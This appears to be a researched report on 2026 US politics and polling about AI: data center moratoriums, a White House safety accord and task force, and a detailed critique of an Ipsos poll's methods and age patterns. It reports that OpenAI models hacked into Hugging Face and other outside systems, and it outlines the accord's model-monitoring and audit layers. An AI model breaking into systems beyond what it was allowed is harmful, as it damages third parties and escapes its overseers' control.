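In Heatmap's May poll, most voters, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, wanted a national moratorium, a temporary government halt on approving or building data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to impose one, but states, counties and cities imposed the moratoriums that took effect in 2026.

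State legislators were the first to try to stop data centers, and at least 12 states had moratorium bills by March 9. New Hampshire's would have stopped construction for one year, while Vermont's would have halted AI data centers until July 2030. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it.

New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium. On June 4 its legislature passed a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, did not sign the bill, but on July 14 she issued a narrower executive order. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the order covers new or expanded data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 to 45,000 homes. The state's environmental agency must hold their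 applications for discretionary permits, which it can choose whether to grant, unless it had declared an application complete before the order. Local permits are unaffected, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

The length of New York's pause is less certain. News reports said it would last up to a year, but the law firm Davis Polk told clients that it will run until the state finishes a study of data centers' environmental impact.

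Texas followed on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told state regulators and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center waiting for a grid connection. No project may move forward until the audit is complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers must disclose their tax breaks, owners, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbors. ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

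Data centers can avoid Abbott's order pausing construction in Texas by generating their own power or by building in areas outside ERCOT, such as El Paso, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The order does not affect data centers already in operation. Abbott set no end date, and his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause "could be for one day". The Data Center Coalition hoped the audit would separate responsible developers from irresponsible ones.

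There were far more local halts. By August, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month moratorium, and voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban by a 72-point margin in early returns.

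Some local governments lacked the power to impose a moratorium on data centers or the money to defend one. Hood County, Texas, twice rejected a moratorium in February after a state senator warned that the county had no legal authority to impose one. Hill County approved the state's first moratorium in May, then withdrew it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million. San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt one in June.

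By September, some governments were pausing data center development before any developer had proposed a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described the pauses as a way to gain time to write rules on land use, water and electricity. The pauses also leave developers uncertain about places where nobody has yet objected to a particular data center.

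## AI warnings and the White House response in September 2026

In September 2026, while towns and states were pausing data centers, the heads of three leading AI companies called for a slowdown in AI. President Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax. Two weeks later he had the same companies sign voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and on October 4 he announced an AI task force. Ipsos began its interviews for the October poll on October 9.

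### Calls for a slowdown

The alarm began when models developed by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The hack set off the latest push for safety measures, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

In the second week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay urging the top US AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, endorsed the idea.

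Amodei asked for cooperation because competitors could overtake a company that slows down alone. This also gives a company worried about safety a reason to want government rules, since rules apply to its competitors too.

The executives also had a lot of money at stake. In late September, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warning is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the company was sincere. Few businesses would choose to frighten investors, but shareholders can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves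 out, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

People also had reason to doubt that companies would act on their own warnings. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions".

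### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump responded to the executives on Monday, September 14, in a series of posts on Truth Social. He called AI risk a hoax, named himself "the Hoax Buster" and asked why the heads of AI companies would want the government to regulate them, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He also claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, but insisted that he was not downplaying the risk, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

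Trump treated fear of AI and opposition to data centers as a single campaign. The Annenberg surveys don't support that, since opposition to data centers grew while views of AI barely changed. Amodei and Altman also ran companies that needed more data centers.

Trump rejected limits mainly because of competition with China. He had urged unrestricted development of AI to outpace China and help the US economy, on the advice of Jensen Huang and David Sacks, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips many AI companies use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Sacks, an investor, had been the White House's "AI czar".

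### The "constitution" of September 29

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event that day. The six companies signed a one-page document, which Basu calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, Trump said the document was "almost like a constitution, in a way" and that he had signed it as president.

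The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that these companies promised to have:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
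2. An internal team with the authority to check that the controls work and that staff are fixing the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and outside reviewers, and makes sure the company acts on them.

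The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share what works. None of the four layers deals with jobs or electricity bills.

The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. A company that ignored its auditor would answer to a committee of its own board.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act on a broken promise, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers and has sometimes treated a broken public commitment as deception. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

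Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. But the accord itself relies on outside evaluators, so the companies must think outsiders can learn something useful, even though developers know their models best. Who should choose the evaluators and see their results is a harder question. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

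Amodei and Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, called it only a start. Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Duball, however, wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

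On the same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". This could cause confusion, because the order applies the term to all AI, including ordinary chatbots, while researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday, October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

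Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, described FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as leading the task force with Clayton. Trump's omission of the FTC five days earlier may therefore have meant little. Ruberry also listed the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members.

Trump directed the group to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

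The task force's only definite duty is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027, about three months after the midterms. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. His announcement did not require AI companies to do anything.

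### Whether federal policy was "hands-off"

Federal policy has been less hands-off than it looks from the accord and the task force alone. Less than four months before Trump promised on September 29 not to "stifle" the technology, his administration had forced an AI company to withdraw its best products.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" through which the government could access top AI models up to 30 days before their release. Officials could use that time to look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

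On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that these actions amounted to licensing, in an article titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

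No federal law requires a company to get a license before selling an AI model. But after June 12, developers had reason to fear that the Commerce Department would make them withdraw any model they released against officials' wishes. A company with that fear may treat a request as an order. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 fits this explanation, although the company may also have had other reasons.

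The word "licensing" suggests more order than there was. Licensing systems normally have published conditions, deadlines and a way to appeal, so companies know in advance what they must do. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to the technology news site The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), so outsiders had little way of knowing what officials tested for or how they decided that a model was safe to release. One forced withdrawal and one limited release are also a small basis for calling the framework a system.

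"Hands-off" accurately describes federal legislation and the rules for most AI products, but not the treatment of the most advanced models, where officials intervened forcefully and with little explanation. This kind of intervention can be harder on a company than a published rule, because nobody outside the government can predict it. It also does little to reassure the public, because people can't see what officials have checked. Some people who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the October poll may not have known that his administration had intervened.

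State law and the courts also limit AI companies. State legislatures had passed rules on narrower subjects such as chatbots and software that makes decisions about people, and Congress had tried and failed to override state AI laws. OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit in California over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs claimed that the company broke a state law against computer intrusion and was responsible even if its model acted on its own. A win for them would give developers a strong financial reason to control their models, regardless of what they promised at the White House.

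### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further in September by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, as the researchers define it, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

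The clause on precursors is the most contentious part. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late if people could not control such a system once it existed, but one that applies earlier may cover products already on sale. The libertarian magazine Reason made that objection in November in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

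The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress and has not become law. By November, Casar was calling a narrower measure a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

### Public opinion during the dispute

A pause had much more support among the public than in Congress. In September, Politico polled more than 2,000 adults and published the results on the 16th, two days after Trump's "hoax" posts. Landymore reported that 48% of respondents thought AI was already advanced enough that developers should pause.

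| View in Politico's September poll | Trump voters in 2024 | Harris voters in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 60% | 70% |
| Pause development | 44% | 58% |
| Keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits | 40% | 28% |

Even among Trump's voters, slightly more wanted a pause than wanted to continue. Overall, 48% of adults wanted a pause. That is below the midpoint between the two groups of voters, which suggests that adults who had voted for neither candidate were less keen on a pause.

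About two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain" that it could, a share that did not differ between Trump and Harris voters. Another 22% put the risk at very small or none. The question was about what AI *could* do, however, and people can accept that something could happen without expecting it. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

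The Economist/YouGov survey followed a few days later, from September 18 to 21. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is much wider than the 10-point gap between Harris and Trump voters on extinction in Politico's poll. Republicans may have followed Trump's lead after September 14, but the polls also asked different questions, which could explain the difference just as well. Someone could see a moderate chance of disaster from "advanced" AI without considering the risks of AI in general "very serious".

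YouGov's finding that concern was rising quickly is better evidence of a change than Politico's single poll, but it can't show whether the cause was the hacking, the executives' warnings or the publicity Trump gave them by replying. Both polls came before the White House meeting, so neither can show whether the accord reassured people.

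## How the October poll was conducted

Everyone who answered the October poll already belonged to KnowledgePanel, so the poll's quality depends on how Ipsos recruits the panel as well as on how it conducted the five days of interviews.

### Recruiting the panel

Ipsos takes the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses, sorts the addresses into groups using other information it holds about them, and picks at random within each group. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ipsos KnowledgePanel® and 5K Omnibus Methodology*, the notes to an October 2025 survey on the same panel, each selected household gets an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and a second letter. Ipsos also telephones households that don't reply, if it can match a phone number to the address.

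People can join online, by calling a free number or by mailing back a paper form, so those without internet access can still sign up. Ipsos then provides them with a tablet and an internet connection. Including them is particularly important in a poll about AI, because they have probably used chatbots less than others have. But they are not quite typical of people without internet access, since they now go online at least to answer surveys.

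When a household joins its panel, Ipsos lists everyone in it and tries to recruit each person aged 13 or over, although this poll included only adults. New members first answer questions about themselves, and Ipsos later uses the answers to draw samples and weight results. Members usually earn points worth $1 or $2 for a survey in this series.

### Drawing the sample

Before each poll, Ipsos compares the panel with the adult population to find which groups are underrepresented. It compares them on sex, age, race, education, region, income, household size, marital status, home ownership and several other characteristics, including whether people voted in 2024 and for whom, according to *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*. Ipsos then gives members of underrepresented groups a higher chance of being invited. For example, if young men made up 10% of adults but only 5% of the panel,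 each young man on the panel would be twice as likely to be invited as a member of a group whose share was right. The people Ipsos invites should then resemble the adult population before anyone has answered.

About two-thirds of invited members usually take part. For the April 2026 poll, Ipsos (2026) invited 3,860 members and completed 2,560 interviews, or 66%. At that rate, it would have needed about 3,800 invitations to get October's 2,545 interviews. People can answer in English or Spanish. Those who don't respond get an email reminder, and harder-to-reach groups get another. In April, Ipsos also removed 75 respondents who had skipped at least half of the questions or were among the fastest 1% to finish.

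### Weighting the answers

Some groups are less likely to answer, so the final sample no longer matches the population. Ipsos corrects for this by weighting. The table shows some of the larger corrections in the April poll.

| Group | Share of April respondents | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Aged 60 and over | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| White, not Hispanic | 64.6% | 59.9% |
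| Hispanic | 15.0% | 18.4% |
| Master's degree or higher | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Voted for Trump in 2024 | 32.4% | 29.5% |
| Voted for Harris in 2024 | 32.6% | 28.6% |
| Did not vote in 2024 or would not say | 33.8% | 40.9% |

Ipsos had already allowed for age and past voting when it chose whom to invite, so most of these gaps probably arose because young people and nonvoters ignored the invitation more often.

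Ipsos weights the sample by raking, or iterative proportional fitting. It adjusts the weights until the sample has the right mix of ages for each sex, then adjusts them again for race, then for education, and so on. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the computer repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match their targets at the same time.

The Census Bureau's Current Population Survey supplies the targets for age and sex, race, education, income, and region (divided into metropolitan and other areas). The bureau's American Community Survey supplies those for the main language of Hispanic adults. Ipsos uses the Associated Press's count of the certified results for the 2024 vote.

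The target for party identification is the least certain, because no official count exists. Ipsos takes it from a yearly Pew Research Center survey and adjusts it for later changes among its own panelists. An error in this target would have little effect on the main AI result. In October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. If Ipsos had wrongly counted 2% of adults as Democrats instead of Republicans, the national figure of 57% would be only 0.3 points too high.

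The correction for age also had little effect on this result. Among adults under 30, 65% called AI bad for society. If they made up 15% of October's respondents, as they did in April, raising their share to 20% added about half a point to the national figure.

### From telephone to online polling

ABC conducted its full-length polls by calling random telephone numbers until January 2024, when it moved to Ipsos's KnowledgePanel. ABC gives no reason for the move in its published account of its methods. Other pollsters have moved away from telephone polling because fewer people answer calls from strangers and interviewers are expensive, and ABC may have had the same reasons. Ipsos stopped recruiting its panel by telephone in 2009, when a growing share of households had only cellphones.

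The switch from telephone to online polling makes older results harder to compare with new ones. People could tell a telephone interviewer that they had no opinion, but online they have to choose one of the answers shown or skip the question. When ABC and the Post asked about Trump's handling of taxes by telephone in July 2019, 9% gave no opinion. In the online poll of April 2026, only 1% skipped the same question. Some of the rise in disapproval between the two polls, from 49% to 61%, may therefore have come from people who would have said "no opinion" on the telephone.

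This affects how to read the 57% who called AI bad for society and the 42% who called it good. Together they make up 99% of adults, and some of them must have had only a slight preference. A middle option would have drawn some people away from both answers. The comparison between April and October 2026 on which party people trust to handle AI isn't affected, because both polls were online.

### The three margins of error

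Ipsos published separate margins of error for the full sample, for registered voters and for questions that only half the sample answered. The third column below shows the margins from the standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), without adjusting for weighting.

| Group | Respondents | Margin before weighting | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,545 | 1.94 points | 2 points |
| Registered voters | 2,032 | 2.17 points | 2.2 points |
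| Half samples | 1,271 to 1,274 | 2.75 points | 2.8 points |

The square root in the formula is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

The published margins are wider because of the design effect. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so it varies more by chance. The usual approximation for the design effect is *n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)², where *n* is the number of respondents, *w* is each respondent's weight and Σ means the sum over all respondents. It equals 1 when everyone has the same weight. If half the respondents count as 0.75 of a person and half as 1.25, it is about 1.06, so the variance is about 6% higher. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which makes it about 3%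 wider in this example.

April's design effect was 1.07, but the figure changes from poll to poll. In July, Ipsos (2026) polled 2,648 adults from the same panel for the Post and gave a margin of 1.9 points, which requires a design effect below 1.05. October's published margins suggest a value between 1.01 and 1.07, assuming it was the same for all three groups. If it were lower, the full-sample margin would have rounded to 1.9, and if it were higher, the margin for registered voters would have rounded to 2.3. The full-sample margin hardly changes across this range, from 1.95 points at the low end to 2.01 at the high end.

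The October poll had a design effect of 1.07, which made its 2,545 respondents about as informative as 2,380 people in a simple random sample with equal weights. Other good surveys have much larger design effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey on AI had one of 1.68, so its 1,330 respondents were equivalent to about 790. Ipsos keeps the figure low by correcting most of the panel's imbalances when it draws the sample, so the weights have less to correct. That makes the results more precise but not necessarily more accurate. If the young adults who join survey panels have unusual views of AI, a low design effect doesn't correct the resulting bias.

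### The margin on a lead

Doubling the margin on a single answer gives only a rough margin for the lead of one answer over another. A more exact formula is:

margin on the lead = 1.96 × √(deff × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares giving each answer and deff is the design effect. The formula comes from scoring each respondent +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for anything else. The average score is the lead, *p*₁ − *p*₂. The average squared score is *p*₁ + *p*₂, because +1 and −1 both become 1 when squared. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, or *p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

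In the poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so *p*₁ + *p*₂ is 0.99 and the lead squared is 0.0225. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.9675. Multiplying this by a design effect of 1.07, dividing by 2,545 and taking the square root gives 0.0202. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error for the lead of 4 points. The table uses the same design effect for three AI results from the October poll.

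| Result | Respondents | Lead | Margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society (57%) or good (42%) | 2,545 | 15 points | 4.0 points |
| The same result, if only half the sample answered | 1,271 | 15 points | 5.6 points |
| AI is good for them personally (50%) or bad (49%) | 2,545 | 1 point | 4.0 points |
| Trust Democrats (26%) or Republicans (19%) more on AI | 1,271 | 7 points | 3.8 points |

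The second row is there because ABC's article, as republished by WOND Radio, says that several questions went to half the sample but doesn't specify which ones. The conclusion holds even with the wider margin, since the share calling AI bad for society was still at least 9 points ahead.

The result on people's own lives is a tie. ABC News wrote that Americans were "more likely to say AI is good for them personally", which is true of the respondents, but the lead is too small to show that it is true of the public. If Americans were exactly evenly divided, about six polls in ten of this size would still show one side ahead by a point or more. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the reported 50% and 49% could be shares that are almost equal or nearly 2 points apart.

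The Democrats' lead on AI is probably real, although it could be as small as 3 points or as large as 11. Its margin of error is smaller than the 5.6 points in the second row, even though both assume half the sample, because the lead depends only on the 45% of people who picked a party and so varies less by chance. Another 49% trusted neither party, and 6% trusted both equally.

### What respondents read

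The Democrats' lead comes from a question about which party people trusted "to do a better job handling" each of 13 subjects, including "Artificial intelligence (AI)". People could also answer "both equally" or "neither". Ipsos randomly varied the order of the subjects and of the parties' names, so neither party benefited from always being listed first.

Everyone rated the parties on the economy and immigration. Half the sample then rated them on AI, taxes, healthcare, the cost of living and corruption in government, while the other half rated them on six other subjects. Splitting the sample let the pollsters cover 13 subjects without asking anyone about more than eight, but it made the margin of error about 40% wider on each of the 11 subjects that only half the sample rated.

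ABC's article paraphrases the other AI questions and quotes only some of the answer options. On AI's effect on society and on people personally, the strongest options used the word "extremely". In all, 57% called AI bad for society, including 17% who chose "extremely bad", so there must have been at least one milder "bad" option. The article quotes "high risk" for possible harms from the growth of AI, "big chance" and "little or no chance" for possible benefits, and "about the right amount" for federal regulation.

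"High risk" can reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a person could call human extinction a high risk while thinking it improbable. "Big chance" is more plainly about likelihood. The poll's figures for harms and benefits are therefore not on the same scale.

ABC's standards require pollsters to disclose the full questionnaire, the overall results for every question and a detailed account of the method. ABC, the Post and Ipsos also belong to the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which recognizes organizations for publishing their methods. Disclosure doesn't prevent badly worded questions, but it lets outsiders find them. ABC also checks questionnaires for leading wording or order, and news releases for selective conclusions, though in this case it was reviewing a poll it had co-sponsored.

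The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before the question about trust, respondents said which party should control the next Congress, with Democrats described as "a check on Trump". Half of the sample had then already considered AI as a contest between the parties when they answered the remaining AI questions, which could have widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is good or bad. The pollsters could check this by comparing the two halves of the sample, but ABC's article doesn't include such a comparison.

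### Nonresponse, panel experience and small groups

Nonresponse could distort the results more than chance does. The error equals the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between their views and respondents' views. In April, 34% of the panelists Ipsos invited did not end up in the sample. If that share was the same in October, and the missing panelists were 10 points less likely than respondents to call AI bad for society even after weighting, the true figure would be about 54% instead of 57%, a difference larger than the poll's 2-point margin of error.

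For the majority to disappear, the missing panelists would have to be 21 points less likely to call AI bad, which is more than the 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. This calculation leaves out the households that never joined the panel, and Ipsos knows much less about them. People who agree to answer surveys for years may differ from their neighbors in ways that age, education and past voting don't capture, such as how much they trust large organizations.

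Members' experience of earlier surveys is another possible source of error. They complete two or three surveys a month, each taking 10 to 15 minutes, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Answering questions about AI may lead members to think about it more or follow news about it more closely. It isn't clear whether this would make them more or less favorable toward AI. Comparing new members with long-standing ones would help show whether experience affects their answers.

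Results for groups are much less precise than national ones. ABC reports results for groups of about 100 people or more, and the margin of error for a group of 100 is about 10 points. Adults under 30 made up 15% of April's respondents. The same share in October would be about 380 people, with a margin of about 5 points if all of them answered the question.

The margin of error for a difference between two groups is even wider. Among adults under 30, 65% said AI is bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39. That 6-point gap has a margin of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between adults under 30 and those aged 40 and over (53%) has a margin of 5 to 6 points, so it is almost certainly real.

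## What the poll found about AI's effect on society and on people's own lives

In the October poll, 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. People were more positive about AI's effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% calling it bad, a difference well within the margin of error. ABC News also reported the shares who chose the strongest answers, "extremely" good and "extremely" bad. Subtracting those from the totals gives the shares who chose milder answers.

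| Answer | Effect on society | Effect on them personally | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Good, but not extremely | 40% | 47% | +7 |
| Bad, but not extremely | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| Extremely bad | 17% | 15% | −2 |

### What the strongest opinions do to the totals

Asked about AI's effect on society, 40% of adults gave the milder "good" answer and 40% the milder "bad" one, give or take a point for rounding. The whole 15-point lead of "bad" over "good" comes from the strongest opinions, with 17% choosing "extremely bad" and 2% choosing "extremely good". About three in ten of those who called AI bad for society said it was extremely bad, while one in twenty of those who called it good said it was extremely good.

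The majority depends on the 17%, whose minds are probably hard to change, while the other four-fifths of adults split evenly. That is no reason to discount the majority, because the 17% are as much a part of the public as anyone else.

That even split is partly due to the answers people could choose from. In an Economist/YouGov poll from March, YouGov (2026) let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did. Another 33% expected mostly negative effects and only 12% mostly positive ones. At the extremes, 14% expected entirely negative effects and 3% entirely positive ones, much like the October result. The milder opinions were tied only in the October poll, which had no middle option. Many of the 40% who chose the mild "good" answer in October may have had mixed feelings.

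Adults were almost evenly divided on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, but the balance differed between milder and extreme answers. The milder answers favored AI, 47% to 34%. The extreme answers went against it by 12 points, with about one adult in seven saying AI was extremely bad for them.

The share choosing "extremely bad" was nearly the same for society as for people's own lives, so nearly all of the difference between the two questions came from people with milder views. Since 57% called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for themselves, at least 7% must have given both answers. The share could be much higher if other people called AI good for society but bad for themselves.

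### Differences by party and age

Democrats were the most negative on both questions, with 63% calling AI bad for society and 55% calling it bad for them personally. Among independents, 58% called it bad for society, but they split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Republicans called AI good for society by 51% to 47%, a lead small enough to be chance in a group of that size, and 57% called it good for them personally.

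Democrats, independents and Republicans all viewed AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society, and by similar amounts. The share saying "bad" was 8 points lower on the personal question among Democrats and 9 points lower among independents, while the share saying "good" was 6 points higher among Republicans.

Adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI's effect on society bad, at 65%, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those aged 40 and over. Even if adults under 30 had answered like those aged 40 and over, a majority of all adults, about 55%, would still have called it bad.

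ABC News reported results by age only for the question about society. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect a negative effect on themselves, at 37%, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups.

### Why young adults judge AI most harshly

Adults under 30 use AI the most, but only slightly more than those aged 30 to 49. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. Daily use was about as common among those aged 30 to 49 (34%) as among those under 30 (31%). The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, also found that adults under 30 used AI the most in November 2025, with 73% using it personally and 58% professionally, and said the gap between generations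 was narrowing.

Heavy use is unlikely to have turned young people against AI. In YouGov's March poll, 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults. People in their 30s and 40s use chatbots nearly as much as young people do but are noticeably less negative. Something else about being young must outweigh the usual link between using AI and approving of it.

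Part of the age gap in some surveys comes from older people's uncertainty. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of people aged 65 and over were unsure, compared with 8% of those under 30. Among people who expected a mainly positive or mainly negative effect, 77% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest expected a negative one, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures. But the October poll offered no "not sure" answer and still found a 12-point age gap.

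Fear for jobs, the usual explanation for young adults' views of AI, helps account for why those views got worse but not for why they are harsher than older people's. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The shares were similar among people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%).

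The threat may feel closer to someone looking for a first job. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reported on a summer survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 by the news site Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab. In that survey, 78% thought it would be difficult to find a job if they were looking for one. Only 3% believed they had lost a job to AI, but another 24% knew someone they believed had. Talev noted that research points to fewer actual losses, and people who lose a job often can't tell whether AI was the reason. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported that nearly half of the young people in another survey expected AI to hurt their careers.

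Other results fit the jobs explanation poorly. CBS News found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 22% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the US economy, compared with 17% of all adults.

Young adults differ more clearly from older adults in how they think AI affects the mind. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 25% of people under 30 said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Among people aged 30 to 49, who use chatbots about as much, 27% said they helped and 14% said they hurt. Rogelberg's *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* reports on a survey led by researchers at the Wharton business school, in which nearly 80% of Generation Z respondents thought AI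 was making people lazier, even as they used it more themselves.

Many people under 30 are still in education or have just left it, so they may have seen classmates use a chatbot to avoid thinking for themselves, or done so themselves. Tangermann (2026), in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, quoted an editorial in the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, whose writers argued that AI "can only degrade" education. A 50-year-old who learned to write without a chatbot has less reason to worry about never developing that skill.

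Young adults have also lost trust in companies faster than other people have. Gallup found that the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell only from 31% to 27%. Young adults' trust dropped in the same year that they turned against AI, but distrust could be a result of disliking AI as well as a cause.

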